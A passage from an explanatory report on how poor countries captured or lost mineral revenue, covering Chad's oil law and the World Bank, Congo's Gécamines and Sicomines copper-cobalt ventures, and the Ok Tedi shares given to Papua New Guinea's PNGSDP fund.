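The law applied only to the first three fields, and only to royalties and dividends. Taxes on the companies' profits went into the general budget without conditions. In 1999 the Bank expected no such taxes until 2014, but high oil prices brought them forward to 2006. In 2005, when Chad received only royalties and dividends, it earned about $300 million from 63 million barrels. In 2008 it earned $1.8 billion from 47 million barrels. Even if royalties and dividends per barrel had tripled between those years, they would have supplied only about $660 million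 of the 2008 total. Most of Chad's oil income in 2008 would thus have fallen outside the law even if nobody had amended it.

### From the first exports to the last repayment

The Bank had an early warning in 2000, when the companies paid Chad an initial bonus of $25 million and the government spent a large part of it on military equipment. The spending broke no rule, because the agreement did not cover the bonus.

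Exports began in October 2003, more than a year ahead of schedule. The Bank had planned for a price of about $15 a barrel, but the average from 2004 to 2007 was $65. Chad received almost $4.4 billion between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the forecast.

In early 2005 the government asked the Bank to let it spend more of the money outside the priority sectors. The Bank urged it to give the law more time. On 29 December the National Assembly changed the law anyway. It abolished the savings fund, and the government used the $36 million in it to cover its deficit. The general budget's share of each $100 in royalties rose to $30, and the priority sectors' share fell to $65. The list of priority sectors now included security, and ministers could add others by decree. The amendment did extend the law to every oilfield, though it still left out company taxes.

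On the day of the vote, the World Bank (2005) pointed out that Chad had promised in its loan agreement not to change the law in ways that would "materially and adversely affect" the programme. The promise resembled a stabilisation clause, except that it protected poor Chadians instead of an investor. Unlike an oil company, they could not claim compensation if the government broke the promise, so enforcement was up to the Bank.

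On 6 January 2006, the Bank suspended eight projects in Chad with about $124 million still to pay out, according to IPS. It also froze $125 million in the London account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. Chad threatened to stop pumping oil and asked the companies to stop paying into the account, which they did for a time. One person told the Bank's evaluators that the lockbox had proved flimsy.

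The Bank backed down in late April, three days before Chad's deadline for halting the oil (Mekay, 2006). It resumed lending, released some of the frozen money and accepted the end of the savings fund. In July the two sides signed a broader agreement that required Chad to spend 70% of its entire budget on priority sectors, which no longer included security. On paper this was stricter than the 1999 law, because it also covered tax revenue. Campaigners objected that it did not undo the earlier damage, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. Chad missed the target in 2007, spending about 58% of its budget on those sectors, mainly because military spending rose sharply.

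By then the Bank wanted to end its involvement. The International Crisis Group describes the alternative as a long and uncertain dispute with the government. In August 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its pipeline-related loans early, and on 5 September Chad paid the remaining $65.7 million, about two weeks' oil income. The World Bank (2008) announced that Chad had "agreed to prepay", without mentioning that the Bank had proposed it. Repayment freed Chad from the Bank's conditions while most of the oil was still in the ground.

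### Why the Bank lost its hold

*An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters 2007) extends the theory of the obsolescing bargain from the oil companies to the Bank. Before construction, the Bank could hold up the project by refusing to take part. Once the pipeline existed, it could withhold only new loans and payments on its other projects. The $124 million it suspended in 2006 was less than half of Chad's oil income in 2005 and about a tenth of the country's oil income in 2007.

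The suspension also hurt people the Bank wanted to help. One Bank project, which had paid for small loans to 8,000 people in the oil region and built 58 classrooms, collapsed when the money stopped. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group called the failure to consider these consequences perhaps the most regrettable part of the Bank's performance.

Freezing the London account was a stronger sanction, because the account held Chad's own money. But the freeze worked only while the companies kept paying into the account, and they had billions of dollars at stake in the fields and the pipeline. They exported about 56 million barrels in 2006, so at $55 a barrel, a month's stoppage would have delayed more than $250 million in sales, most of it theirs. The companies had wanted the Bank in the project to protect them from the government, but when the Bank and the government fell out, it was safer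 for the companies to do what the government asked.

Within days of the suspension, the Center for Global Development's *Overcoming the Oil Curse* (2006) predicted that it was unlikely to make a difference. This was nearly right, because although the pressure won a promise that covered the whole budget, the Bank was no better able to enforce it than the old one. *Betting on oil*, a journal article on the project, argues that outside donors are unlikely to overcome these problems in undemocratic states and may even do harm. One country is weak evidence for such a general claim, though the European Union had a similar experience. According to the International Crisis Group, the EU failed to talk Chad out of a deal to market part of the country's own crude, and then also accepted early repayment of its loans.

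### Roads, empty clinics and the oversight board

The evaluators rated the programme unsatisfactory and mainly blamed the government's lack of commitment, which they thought no other design could have overcome. This conclusion is convenient for the Bank, although they also criticised the Bank's design and supervision. It is also incomplete, because the Bank wrote the conditions in case the government changed its mind about spending the money on services such as schools, and the conditions failed to prevent this.

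Some of the money did reach the priority sectors. Their share of spending rose from 49% to 58% between 2004 and 2007, and the evaluators think it would probably have been lower without the Bank. Paved roads grew from 300 kilometres in 2001 to 1,200 in 2008, and the share of people with clean water rose from 34% to 48% between 2000 and 2007. But child mortality rose slightly over the same period, from 205 to 209 deaths per 1,000.

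One reason is that the law set targets for how much the government spent, not for what it got for the money, so wasteful building counted as much as useful building. The government built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres, but most lacked the staff, equipment or medicine they needed to open. A block of classrooms paid for with oil money cost about $64,000, twice as much as one paid for from the ordinary budget.

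The oversight board was arguably more successful, though only partly. The evaluators found its staff competent and called the board an "excellent and exciting idea". The wider arrangements also made Chad's oil receipts unusually easy to track by African standards, because the companies published their exports and prices. But the board had too few staff to check the spending, and ministries seldom answered its requests for information. Chadians could find out roughly how much oil money came in, but not how the government spent most of it. In 2008 the government replaced every board member except the chairman without consulting the groups that the civil society members were supposed to represent.

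The producing region's share lasted longer than the savings fund. The region received about $110 million from 2005 to 2008 for projects including water supplies, markets, electricity and a stadium. Politicians interfered in the choice of projects, and towns did better than villages. Still, the government kept paying, perhaps because the sums were small and the recipients could tell when a payment was missing.

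The Bank briefly considered paying part of the oil money directly to citizens, as Alaska does, but rejected the idea as impractical and too great an intrusion on Chad's sovereignty. Payments would have been difficult in a vast country with few banks, but they might have given Chadians a reason to defend the law. The savings fund had few defenders inside the country, and the government claimed that civil society groups had asked for it to be abolished.

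### A government at war

Chad's government told the evaluators that they had given too little attention to the fighting. War broke out in 2003 in Darfur, across the border in Sudan, and refugees fled into Chad. Rebels attacked the capital, N'Djamena, in April 2006 and February 2008. The government described them as mercenaries paid by Sudan. The second attack destroyed the petroleum ministry and its records. No government would have kept to a school-building target while rebels were fighting in its capital, and the 1999 law had no exception for emergencies.

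This is a good argument for a larger army budget, but it doesn't excuse the rest of the government's record. By 2008 the government awarded almost half of public contracts without competition, up from a third in 2005. It had also begun pressing for changes to the law more than a year before the first of those attacks on the capital. In 2005 Déby removed the limit on presidential terms through a referendum that the opposition boycotted. Some observers saw bad government as a cause of the rebellion. The evaluators suggested that a ceiling on military and other non-priority spending might have worked better than a minimum for priority spending. The government could then have decided how to defend itself within an agreed sum, although the Bank would have had the same trouble enforcing the ceiling.

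Oil continued to pay for most of the state budget, which roughly quadrupled between 2004 and 2014. In 2014 the government borrowed more than $1 billion from the commodity trader Glencore, repayable in crude, to buy Chevron's share of the fields. The oil price collapsed within months. Repayments then took much of the country's oil income, and Chad had to renegotiate the debt in 2015, 2018 and 2022. Déby died in 2021 of wounds from another battle with rebels, and his son took over. In 2023 the new government nationalised the oil assets that ExxonMobil had just sold.

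## Copper and cobalt joint ventures in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more cobalt than any other country and is the second-largest producer of copper. Like Botswana, it put its best deposits into companies that the state owns jointly with foreign firms. From 2012 to 2020 the foreign partners sold about $35 billion of metal, and the state mining company, Gécamines, received $564 million in royalties, or 1.6% of those sales. None of these ventures had paid a dividend before 2020, according to *Synthese du rapport de controle de l'Inspection Generale des Finances* (2022), from the government's auditors. The ventures also paid taxes, but not all of that money reached the budget. In 2011 about half of the country's mining revenue reached the budget and a third stayed inside state companies, according to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative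 (EITI).

### Gécamines as gatekeeper

State-owned Gécamines was once a leading copper producer, and President Mobutu Sese Seko reportedly used its money to reward his supporters. Its output collapsed in the early 1990s, but it still held the country's best mining permits and began to sell them. The Carter Center's *A State Affair* (2017) traces what followed. The first sales, in 1997, helped the rebel leader Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Mobutu and then fight off Rwanda and Uganda. The 2002 mining code, which the World Bank promoted, was supposed to let investors apply for permits at a public registry. But one clause let state companies keep and sell their most valuable permits, so investors still had to deal with Gécamines.

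Between 2000 and 2008, Gécamines signed 24 partnership contracts covering all its known available reserves. It kept minority stakes and earned most of its income from signing bonuses, royalties and share sales. A signing bonus benefits whoever is in office when the contract is signed, whereas dividends arrive years later, perhaps under another government. Gécamines signed scores of contracts in the years before the 2006 and 2011 elections. In 2011, sales of its stakes brought in a quarter of all mining revenue.

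From 2009 to 2014, Gécamines earned $1.5 billion from its partnerships and passed less than 5% of it to the treasury. The Carter Center could not reliably match $750 million of the income due between 2011 and 2014 to the company's partnership accounts. It traced about half of that sum to uses such as debt repayments and asset purchases but could not find the rest.

Gécamines' chairman, Albert Yuma, rejected such criticism in 2018 and blamed the foreign producers for the industry's small contribution to the country (Engineering News' *Congo State miner blames foreign investors for underdevelopment*). The 2022 audit supports both sides. The auditors found that the partners had drained the ventures and that Gécamines had misused much of the money it received.

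### Five sales to offshore companies

The best-known estimate of Congo's losses comes from the Africa Progress Panel, chaired by former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan. *Equity in Extractives* (Watkins, 2013) examined five sales of state mining assets between 2010 and 2012 to offshore companies linked to Israeli investor Dan Gertler's Fleurette Group. Where the buyer resold the asset, the panel calculated the loss as the resale price minus what the state received. Two buyers had not resold, so the panel used the average of several commercial valuations in place of the resale price.

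| Asset ($ million) | State received | Resale price or valuation | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of Kolwezi, all of Comide | 63.5 | 685.8 | 622.3 |
| 50% of SMKK | 15 | 75 | 60 |
| Sodifor | 60 | 103 | 43 |
| 25% of Kansuki | 17 | 133 | 116 |
| 20% of Mutanda | 120 | 633.6 | 513.6 |
| Total | 275.5 | 1,630 | 1,355 |

The total, which the panel rounded to $1.36 billion, was almost twice the country's yearly budget for health and education.

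The clearest case is SMKK, a copper and cobalt venture owned equally by the London-listed mining company ENRC and the state mining company Gécamines. ENRC had the right to buy Gécamines' half before anyone else, but gave up that right. In December 2009 it paid $25 million to Emerald Star, a company in the British Virgin Islands, for an option on shares that Emerald Star did not yet own. Two months later Gécamines sold the shares to Emerald Star for $15 million, and ENRC then bought them for another $50 million. Within months, ENRC had paid $75 million for shares it could have bought directly, five times what the state received.

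The larger figures are less certain. Valuations of the Mutanda stake ranged from $353 million to $965 million, which would put the total loss between $1.07 billion and $1.69 billion. Gécamines valued the stake at $137 million and cited an even lower valuation by the bank BNP Paribas. BNP said it had not prepared that valuation for a sale, and the valuation used data from at least a year before the sale. Even if Gécamines was right about Mutanda, the five losses would add up to about $860 million.

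Kolwezi is different because Gécamines had just cancelled the contract of the mine's previous operator, First Quantum. The new buyer therefore took on a legal dispute, which should have lowered the price. In 2012, ENRC agreed to pay First Quantum $1.25 billion to settle its claims to Kolwezi and other mines. The settlement supports a discount for legal risk, but it also shows how much the assets were worth to ENRC.

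The panel did not examine whether anyone had broken the law. Glencore, a trading company and partner in Mutanda and Kansuki, denied impropriety, as did ENRC. According to the campaign group Global Witness, Gertler called the accusations against him "false and unsubstantiated", and his spokesperson said his business had helped Congo's economy. The United States sanctioned Gertler in 2017 over his Congolese deals. In 2022 Glencore pleaded guilty in the United States to a bribery scheme that included payments in Congo. Neither the sanctions nor the guilty plea established a fair price for the five assets.

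### How a minority shareholder ends up with nothing

A partner that controls a joint company can take out most of the profit before it is recorded. Suppose a mine sells $100 of copper, costs $50 to run and pays no tax. A partner that owns 32% should receive $16 of the $50 profit.

| Step taken by the majority owner | Profit left | 32% share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $16.00 |
| Buys the copper at a 10% discount | $40 | $12.80 |
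| Has its own contractors overcharge by $10 | $30 | $9.60 |
| Collects $30 on loans it made to the mine | $0 | $0 |

The majority owner now has the whole $50. It earns $10 by reselling the copper, $10 through its contractors and $30 as a lender. The loan payments may be fair, because somebody had to pay for the mine and lenders are normally paid before shareholders. But they drain money from the mine if the interest rate is excessive or the loan paid for inflated costs.

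The Inspection générale des finances found that the partners in Gécamines' ventures had put in no capital of their own and had borrowed from related companies at what the auditors called exorbitant cost. It also found that the partners gave much of the work to affiliates and sold the metal to affiliates at a discount. Investment costs generally ran to about 170% of the forecasts, and Gécamines had not checked them. The auditors' published summary does not list the interest rates or discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the missing profit went to the partners and how much reflected the ordinary cost of building mines.

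The size of the minority stake was also a problem. Nobody had independently valued the deposits that Gécamines contributed, so its share depended on bargaining. At Tenke Fungurume, the richest of them, that share fell from 45% in 1996 to 17.5% in 2005 and recovered only to 20% after a contract review.

That review also introduced royalties on sales, which a venture can reduce by underpricing its sales but not by inflating its costs. The rates ranged from 1% to 2.5%, but Tenke Fungurume paid no royalty. A 2.5% royalty there would have brought Gécamines $360 million between 2012 and 2020. In 2015 Gécamines permanently transferred its royalty from Kamoto, a large Glencore mine, to an offshore company, Africa Horizons, which had collected $88 million in royalties by 2020. Gécamines told the auditors that the deal reflected the expected value of the royalties and the risk that the venture would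 collapse.

Secrecy made such deals harder to stop. Gécamines and a subsidiary sold their combined 25% of the Metalkol venture in April 2016, but the public learned of the sale only in October, through a Bloomberg report (Carter Center (2016)).

### Sicomines: copper in exchange for roads

The largest venture, Sicomines, combined a mine with a public works programme. Congo set it up in 2008 with a group of Chinese companies led by China Railway and Sinohydro. The Chinese side owns 68%, and Gécamines and its subsidiary own 32%. Under the original plan, Chinese lenders would provide $3 billion for the mine and $6 billion for roads, hospitals and other infrastructure, at a time when Congo's annual budget was $2.7 billion. The mine's profits would repay both sets of loans, and the venture was exempt from tax.

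Zimmerman (2025) explains in *Sicomines Copper-Cobalt Mine* that the plan shrank almost at once. The IMF objected that Congo had guaranteed the loans while asking other creditors for debt relief. In October 2009 the partners cut the infrastructure money to $3 billion, and Congo reportedly withdrew its guarantee for the mine loan. China's Export-Import Bank stopped lending in 2012 after Congo refused to provide more security, then returned in 2013. Commercial production began in November 2015.

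At first, all profits were to go towards repaying the loans. In 2017 President Joseph Kabila, Laurent-Désiré's son, agreed to an amendment that sent 35% to the shareholders, reportedly without telling his mines ministry. Of every $100 of profit, the Chinese companies now received $23.80, Gécamines' side $11.20 and lenders $65. Gécamines got dividends sooner, but slower repayment made the bank less willing to release money for roads. The amendment stayed secret until an EITI review uncovered it in 2021.

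### The 2023 audit

Félix Tshisekedi, who succeeded Kabila in 2019, ordered an investigation of the deal. *Conclusions de l'Inspection Generale des Finances sur la Convention de Collaboration* (2023) reported that Sicomines had spent $822 million on infrastructure in 14 years, or 27% of the promised $3 billion. The auditors judged $287 million of this ineligible under the contract. They found no sign of the planned 31 hospitals, 145 health centres, two universities or 5,000 homes.

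The contract explains part of the shortfall. The bank had capped the first phase of infrastructure lending at $1.053 billion until the mine's second phase began, and Sicomines had delivered 78% of that amount.

The auditors also showed how little the Chinese companies had paid for control. Sicomines' share capital was $100 million. The Chinese side put in $68 million and lent Gécamines the other $32 million, which Gécamines repaid with $11 million in interest, deducted from its dividends. The partners did not count the deposits as capital. If they had, any value above $68 million would have given Gécamines a majority. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the Chinese companies, which also arranged about $3 billion of loans for the mine. If the loans counted as their contribution, the deposits would have had to be worth more than $3 billion to earn Gécamines half.

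Two of the audit's headline figures are weak. The audit values the deposits at $90.9 billion by multiplying the metal in the ground by the day's prices, without deducting the cost of mining it. It also gives a value of $76.6 billion after costs, based on a 2021 study. But the reserves in that study, 4.7 million tonnes of copper and 95,000 tonnes of cobalt, would sell for only about $52 billion even at $10,000 and $50,000 a tonne.

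The other is the estimate that Sicomines lost $7.4 billion by selling its metal to its Chinese shareholders at half the world price. This implies that the metal was worth $14.7 billion. If the mine had produced 200,000 tonnes of copper a year from 2016 to October 2022, a generous assumption, the copper would have brought in about $9.6 billion at an average price of $7,000 a tonne. Cobalt might have added $2 billion. The real discount was therefore probably smaller than half. But Sicomines sold only to these shareholders, and even a 10% discount would have moved about $1 billion out of the joint company.

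Jules Alingete Key, the head of the audit office, described the deal as "akin to an unacceptable economic colonisation", and the Chinese embassy dismissed the audit, according to allAfrica. The auditors wanted at least $20 billion of infrastructure (*Congo watchdog wants billions of dollars more From China infra deal*). On the shareholding, the Chinese directors had already said at a board meeting in 2018 that the 2008 agreements and the company's statutes remained the only basis for the partnership.

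### The revision of 2024

Congo's government announced $7 billion of infrastructure from its deal with China, but the published terms in Reuters' *Congo's $7bn infrastructure deal with China will depend on copper prices* (2024) add up to $6.6 billion. The Sicomines joint venture will provide $324 million a year from 2024 to 2040, mostly for roads, for a total of $5.5 billion. A further loan of $300 million brings the new money to $5.8 billion, and the $822 million already spent makes up the rest.

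The yearly payment also shrinks if copper falls below $8,000 a tonne. It declines steadily to half at $6,600 and nothing at $5,200, so Congo would lose road money just as its other copper income fell. If the price reaches $12,000, 30% of the additional profit goes to more infrastructure. Copper futures in New York have traded above that level in 2026.

A Congolese civil society coalition, CNPAV, claimed that Congo should have received another $132 million in 2024, when copper averaged $9,144 a tonne (Infos.cd). This seems mistaken, because the extra payments start only at $12,000 a tonne. The coalition's broader complaint about tying public works to the copper price is stronger. Because the $324 million a year for public works comes out of Sicomines' profit, Gécamines in effect pays for 32% of it, or $104 million a year, through lower potential dividends. Sicomines will remain exempt from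 tax until 2040.

The shareholding did not change, but Gécamines gained a 1.2% royalty and the right to market 32% of the output, according to NorvanReports' *DRC strikes new $7 billion mine road-financing deal with China*. At 2023 output and $8,000 a tonne, the royalty on copper is worth about $20 million a year. The marketing right may matter more, because it lets Gécamines sell about 66,000 tonnes of copper a year to outsiders and compare the price with what the Chinese shareholders pay, as Botswana does with its diamond auctions.

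Congo also received 40% of the company that owns the Busanga hydroelectric dam (Foxtime's *Felix Antoine Tshisekedi a preside la ceremonie du contrat minier renegocie*). Sicomines had paid the dam's entire $596 million cost, but the Chinese partners had regarded the investment as their own.

More bargaining is likely. The partners expect to repay the loans by 2028 and then renegotiate the company's capital, according to EITI's *Sicomines*. In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) announced that the government had hired it to advise on a full audit of the project.

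### Export quotas and American buyers

Since 2025 the government has also tried to raise the price of cobalt, which it can do because Congo produces about 70% of the world's supply. It banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. China imported only 5,000 tonnes of Congolese cobalt products from January to April 2026, down from almost 200,000 tonnes in the same months of 2025 (Home, *Congo pivots westward under cover of cobalt controls*, 2026). The presidency expected large tax receipts from the policy in 2026, despite pressure from Chinese operators (Africa Intelligence, *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market*, 2026).

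An export quota does not prevent a mine from selling to its owner at a discount. It also makes permission to export valuable, which gives officials a new benefit to hand out.

Gécamines is also expanding its own trading. In October 2026 it was close to an agreement with the commodity trader Vitol (Africa Intelligence's *Gécamines and trading firm Vitol on verge of finalising crucial agreement* (2026)).

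American investors are entering the industry mainly by buying from other foreigners. In February 2026, Orion CMC, a consortium backed by the US government and an Abu Dhabi fund, agreed to buy 40% of Glencore's holdings in two Congolese mines, Kamoto and Mutanda. MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026) reported in October that the purchase was in its final stages. By December, checks on the assets had delayed it, and Glencore was aiming for a milestone in March (Peyper, 2026, *Glencore aims for March milestone in $9bn DRC copper deal*). Glencore will receive the purchase price, and the deal will not restore the Mutanda shares that Gécamines sold in 2011 or the Kamoto royalty that it gave up in 2015.

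### Sicomines and Debswana compared

Botswana and Congo both kept their main contracts secret, so secrecy alone cannot explain why Botswana did better. Botswana's officials at least knew the business through their seats on the boards of Debswana and De Beers. Congo's agreement with the Chinese companies provided for a joint review every year, but by 2022 the two sides had held only two, in 2010 and 2016.

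Botswana appoints as many directors as De Beers to the board of their joint venture, whereas Gécamines' representatives at Sicomines could speak but not block a decision. In January 2010 Gécamines refused to approve the mine's feasibility study unless its partners looked for more reserves and cut costs. The board accepted several of its requests, but the shareholders' meeting approved the study the same day without addressing its objections. In 2018 Gécamines' directors asked for a valuation of the deposits and a stake of at least 49%. The Chinese directors replied that such ideas could apply only to future ventures.

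Botswana and Congo differ most in how the money reaches the public. Botswana takes most of its diamond income as tax, which does not depend on its shares in Debswana. Sicomines pays no tax, so Congo relies on dividends from a company it does not control and on roads its partners build.

Gécamines reported $1.9 billion of partnership income to the auditors but had put only $57.5 million of it into its own production equipment. It also said it had given the state $592 million in tax advances and loans, but the auditors found only $178 million of that in the public accounts. They also could not find the state's $175 million share of the Sicomines signing bonus in those accounts.

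Congo bargained from a much weaker position than Botswana. Gécamines made many of its early deals during a war, when copper was cheap and politicians wanted cash for elections. Botswana was at peace and had new deposits to offer. By 2008, Gécamines had committed all its known reserves, so it had little left to exchange for better terms.

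## Papua New Guinea's Ok Tedi mine and the shares given to a trust

In February 2002, the Australian mining group BHP (by then BHP Billiton) gave its 52% stake in Papua New Guinea's Ok Tedi copper and gold mine to a new non-profit company in Singapore, the PNG Sustainable Development Program (PNGSDP). PNGSDP was to spend the dividends for the benefit of Papua New Guineans, and BHP received legal protection against claims over the mine's pollution. Papua New Guinea's government cancelled PNGSDP's shares in 2013 but failed to gain control of the money PNGSDP had already saved.

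### A polluting mine that the government wanted to keep

The mine lies in the mountains of Western Province, above a tributary of the Fly River. A dam meant to hold its tailings (the ground rock left after processing) collapsed in 1984, and the mine released its waste into the river instead. The World Socialist Web Site (2002), a fierce critic of the company, put the discharge at 80,000 tons a day for two decades and said it contained copper, zinc, cadmium and lead. The pollution disrupted the lives of about 50,000 people downstream. Landowners sued BHP in Australia, and the two sides settled in 1996.

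In late 2000, BHP proposed to close the mine early. The state owned 30% of it and relied on its revenue. Prime Minister Mekere Morauta accepted that the mine would do further damage but thought the country would gain more by keeping it open, according to the Singapore High Court's *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2019). When it withdrew, BHP Billiton (2002) said that the affected landowners also opposed early closure.

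BHP could not close the mine without the other shareholders' agreement, and it refused to stay. It did not want to give its shares to the government because it was concerned about corruption and the public service's limited capacity, according to an account republished in London Mining Network's *The Ok Tedi mine in PNG*. Morauta seems to have agreed, since the Lowy Institute quotes him as saying that PNGSDP was designed "to protect it from sticky fingers".

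Giving the shares to the trust cost BHP nothing in its accounts, because it had already written off its $148 million share of the mine's net assets in June 2001. It expected the mine to last only another ten years.

### Rules for the money and the board

PNGSDP is a company limited by guarantee, a form that suits charities because it has no shareholders to claim the profits. Its members promise only to pay a small sum if the company is wound up. The negotiators chose to incorporate it in Singapore partly for the country's strict company law and partly for its taxes.

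BHP appointed three of the seven directors, and three Papua New Guinean agencies appointed one each. The seventh director had to be based in Singapore. BHP Billiton (2002) named its nominees that May, with the economist Ross Garnaut as chairman, and said they would act entirely independently of the company.

The Program Rules divided the dividends that remained after PNGSDP had met its running costs and other obligations. PNGSDP put two-thirds into a long-term fund and spent one-third on current projects. It had to spend a third of the project money on Western Province and the rest on the country as a whole, so the province that had suffered the pollution was sure of only a ninth of this money while the mine was running. After the mine closed, the fund was to pay for projects for up to 40 years. In any year it could spend only the interest it had earned plus 2.5% of its capital.

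Every year PNGSDP had to send audited accounts and a report on its projects to the government, BHP and the mining company. It could not change the Program Rules unless both the government and BHP agreed in writing. The right to appoint directors did not have this protection. Charles Mercey, the banker who mediated the talks, later testified that the two sides had considered protecting that right and "chose not to".

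In return for the shares, the government gave up its right to take regulatory action against BHP, and parliament wrote the main terms into law. PNGSDP also promised to cover any claims against BHP for pollution after BHP's exit. PNGSDP, a company created to help villagers, would therefore have paid any damages that villagers won from BHP for that later pollution.

### The takeover of 2013

The first complaints came within a year. In January 2003 the governor of Western Province, Bob Danaya, threatened to join landowners in shutting the mine unless its operators disclosed more about the Singapore company, according to the Post Courier's *Threat to shut OK Tedi down* (2003).

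PNGSDP's shares then became much more valuable. During the commodity boom, Ok Tedi made far more money than expected and became the country's largest mine and revenue earner (Development Policy Centre, 2013). PNGSDP's stake also rose from 52% to 63% when a shareholder with 18% left, because PNGSDP then held 52 of every 82 remaining shares.

Peter O'Neill won the 2012 election and ordered an investigation into how PNGSDP used its assets. His government argued that a foreign company should have no part in running PNGSDP and that Papua New Guineans were qualified to fill all its senior posts. In October, PNGSDP's directors ended BHP's right to appoint three of them, but gave that right to the three directors then in those seats, who could now choose their own successors. Garnaut left, and Morauta took over as chairman. Price, in *'A sad day for PNG'*, blamed government pressure for Garnaut's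 departure.

O'Neill warned that he might not extend the mine's operation unless BHP agreed to change the terms of its ownership. BHP replied that it had "no association whatsoever" with the mine or PNGSDP (The National, 2013). This was an exaggeration, because BHP could still veto changes to the Program Rules. An association representing areas affected by the mine supported O'Neill.

The government offered to negotiate a purchase of the shares, but the talks failed. On 19 September 2013, parliament cancelled PNGSDP's shares, issued the same number to the state, and left the prime minister to decide whether to pay compensation. It also gave the government power to restructure PNGSDP. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PNG government takes control of Ok Tedi mine*, parliament repealed BHP's immunity too, which undid both sides of the 2002 exchange. PNGSDP took its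 claim to international arbitration, but the tribunal ruled in 2015 that it had no jurisdiction.

The takeover was a version of the obsolescing bargain in which the investor had already left. PNGSDP had no new investment to withhold. It had no engineers to withhold either, because the mine's staff worked for the mining company, which the state now owned entirely.

### The court case in Singapore

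Parliament could cancel the shares because the mining company was registered in Papua New Guinea. PNGSDP was registered in Singapore, so the government needed a court there to enforce any claim to control it. In October 2013 the government tried to install its own managers, and PNGSDP went to court to stop it. PNGSDP's members also abolished the three state agencies' right to appoint directors. When the main lawsuit began in 2014, PNGSDP's assets exceeded $1.33 billion. A judge barred PNGSDP from changing its board or removing assets from the long-term fund until the case was over.

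The government argued that it was the legitimate guardian of the public's interest because the people had elected it. It claimed that an unwritten agreement from 2001 gave it permanent rights to oversee PNGSDP. Without oversight, it said, the directors could abandon PNGSDP's purpose and use the money for their own ends. PNGSDP replied that the written contracts contained the whole agreement, and that its founders had always meant it to become self-governing, like the Ford Foundation.

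The High Court rejected the government's claims in 2019, and the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) dismissed the appeal the following April. The appeal judges saw "some intuitive attraction" in the government's case but thought it implausible that two sides with expensive lawyers had left such important terms out of the contracts.

The judgment gave the government some of what it wanted. The judges ruled that PNGSDP's directors can't change its purpose, because that purpose is part of the Program Rules, which they can't amend without the government's consent. The government can also sue if PNGSDP breaks those rules. The government doesn't control the board, but it can insist that PNGSDP spend the money on Papua New Guineans.

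The dispute had lasted more than six years. PNGSDP said both sides' legal fees could have been much better spent on development, according to The National's *Court dismisses Govt’s appeal*.

### The fund in 2025 and 2026

PNGSDP has received no dividends from the mine since 2012 and funds itself from its investments. Its long-term fund held $1.63 billion at the end of 2023 (PNGSDP 2024) and has since grown to about $2 billion, according to the *Independent Review* (2026) that PNGSDP, under its own rules, commissioned from the consultancy Kroll. From 2023 to 2025, PNGSDP earned about $632 million and spent $184 million, including its running costs.

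The Program Rules require PNGSDP to choose "low risk investments as determined by the Board". In 2016 it held 85% of its portfolio in fixed-interest securities. It now aims to hold 85% in growth assets, including shares, private companies and property. Kroll found that this complied with the rules, and the strategy has worked so far, with the portfolio returning 11.9% a year over three years against a target of 7.4%. Still, the board could make this change without outside approval because it decides what counts as low risk.

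Kroll learned of no serious failures of governance, but it did not audit spending or visit any projects. It found that PNGSDP had only begun to apply its conflict-of-interest policy. PNGSDP's financial auditors use a materiality threshold of $30 million, so a smaller error might not affect their opinion of the accounts. That threshold may suit a $2 billion fund, but it is more than half of what PNGSDP spent in 2025. A member of PNGSDP's audit committee considered it too high.

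### What the villagers received

Villagers received compensation from the mining company, separately from PNGSDP's projects. They negotiated it through Community Mine Continuation Agreements. In return for a package of benefits, they let the mine keep operating and released its past and future shareholders from claims over future environmental damage. BHP said that more than 95% of the affected communities had signed by February 2002. The villagers had little bargaining power, because closing the mine would have ended its payments without repairing the river.

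PNGSDP now provides services that governments provide in most countries. Its health teams fly to remote villages, stay for several days and return about every six weeks. They reached more than 90,000 people in 2025. PNGSDP also pays for the entire malaria programme in Western Province and runs a distance-learning scheme that enrolled 2,097 secondary pupils in 2025.

PNGSDP reported that malaria cases among its outpatients fell by 76% between 2022 and 2023. The figure is encouraging, but it covers only people who came to its clinics, and there is no comparison with villages the teams did not visit. Kroll could not reliably assess the effects of any of the programmes. Kroll interviewed only two residents of the province, both members of PNGSDP's advisory council.

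Since the takeover, the government has given 33% of the mining company to bodies representing Western Province's government and landowners. Some of the dividends therefore reach local institutions without passing through PNGSDP.

### Savings without voters

Papua New Guinea's poor record of saving mineral revenue is the best argument for PNGSDP's independence. *PNG's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Leng and Howes 2022) lists an earlier stabilisation fund, the "infamous trust funds of the early 2000s" and an aborted plan for a new fund in 2011 and 2012. Parliament passed a law to create a sovereign wealth fund in 2015, but seven years later the government had still not set it up. If BHP had given its shares to the state in 2002, the state would have had no reliable place to save the dividends. It might have spent some of them well, but $2 billion would probably not be available to Western Province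 today.

The case against PNGSDP is that the people it served had no power over it, since they could not elect or remove its directors. Unlike Alaskans, they also had no individual payment to lose. When O'Neill moved against PNGSDP, at least one local association took his side. The directors then responded to complaints about accountability with rules that let them choose their successors, which made matters worse.

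Greater legitimacy might not have saved the shares. Western Province elected only four of parliament's 111 members, so O'Neill could have passed the law even if every voter there had opposed it. A board with more government appointees might have avoided the takeover by giving the government what it wanted. Public support might at least have made it harder for the government to take the shares without compensation.

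PNGSDP's independence protected the money it had moved abroad, but not its future income from the mine. The London account for Chad's oil money had the same weakness.

### When the donor leaves

BHP received legal protection when it transferred the shares, but the public's benefit depended on what the shares later earned. Papua New Guineans were lucky that the price of copper rose. If it had fallen, BHP would still have been protected, and PNGSDP might have owned most of an unprofitable mine with a ruined river downstream.

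Owning the shares also gave PNGSDP a conflict of interest. The 2002 agreement required the mining company to dredge sediment from the river, at a cost of $35 million a year. PNGSDP owned 52% of the company, so it bore about $18 million of this before tax through lower profits, and it would have borne the same proportion of the cost of any further work to protect the river. Its income also depended on keeping open a mine that BHP had wanted to close. Any public-interest body has a similar problem if it depends on income from shares in a company it is supposed to restrain. The OpenAI Foundation may come to have this problem because of its stake in OpenAI.

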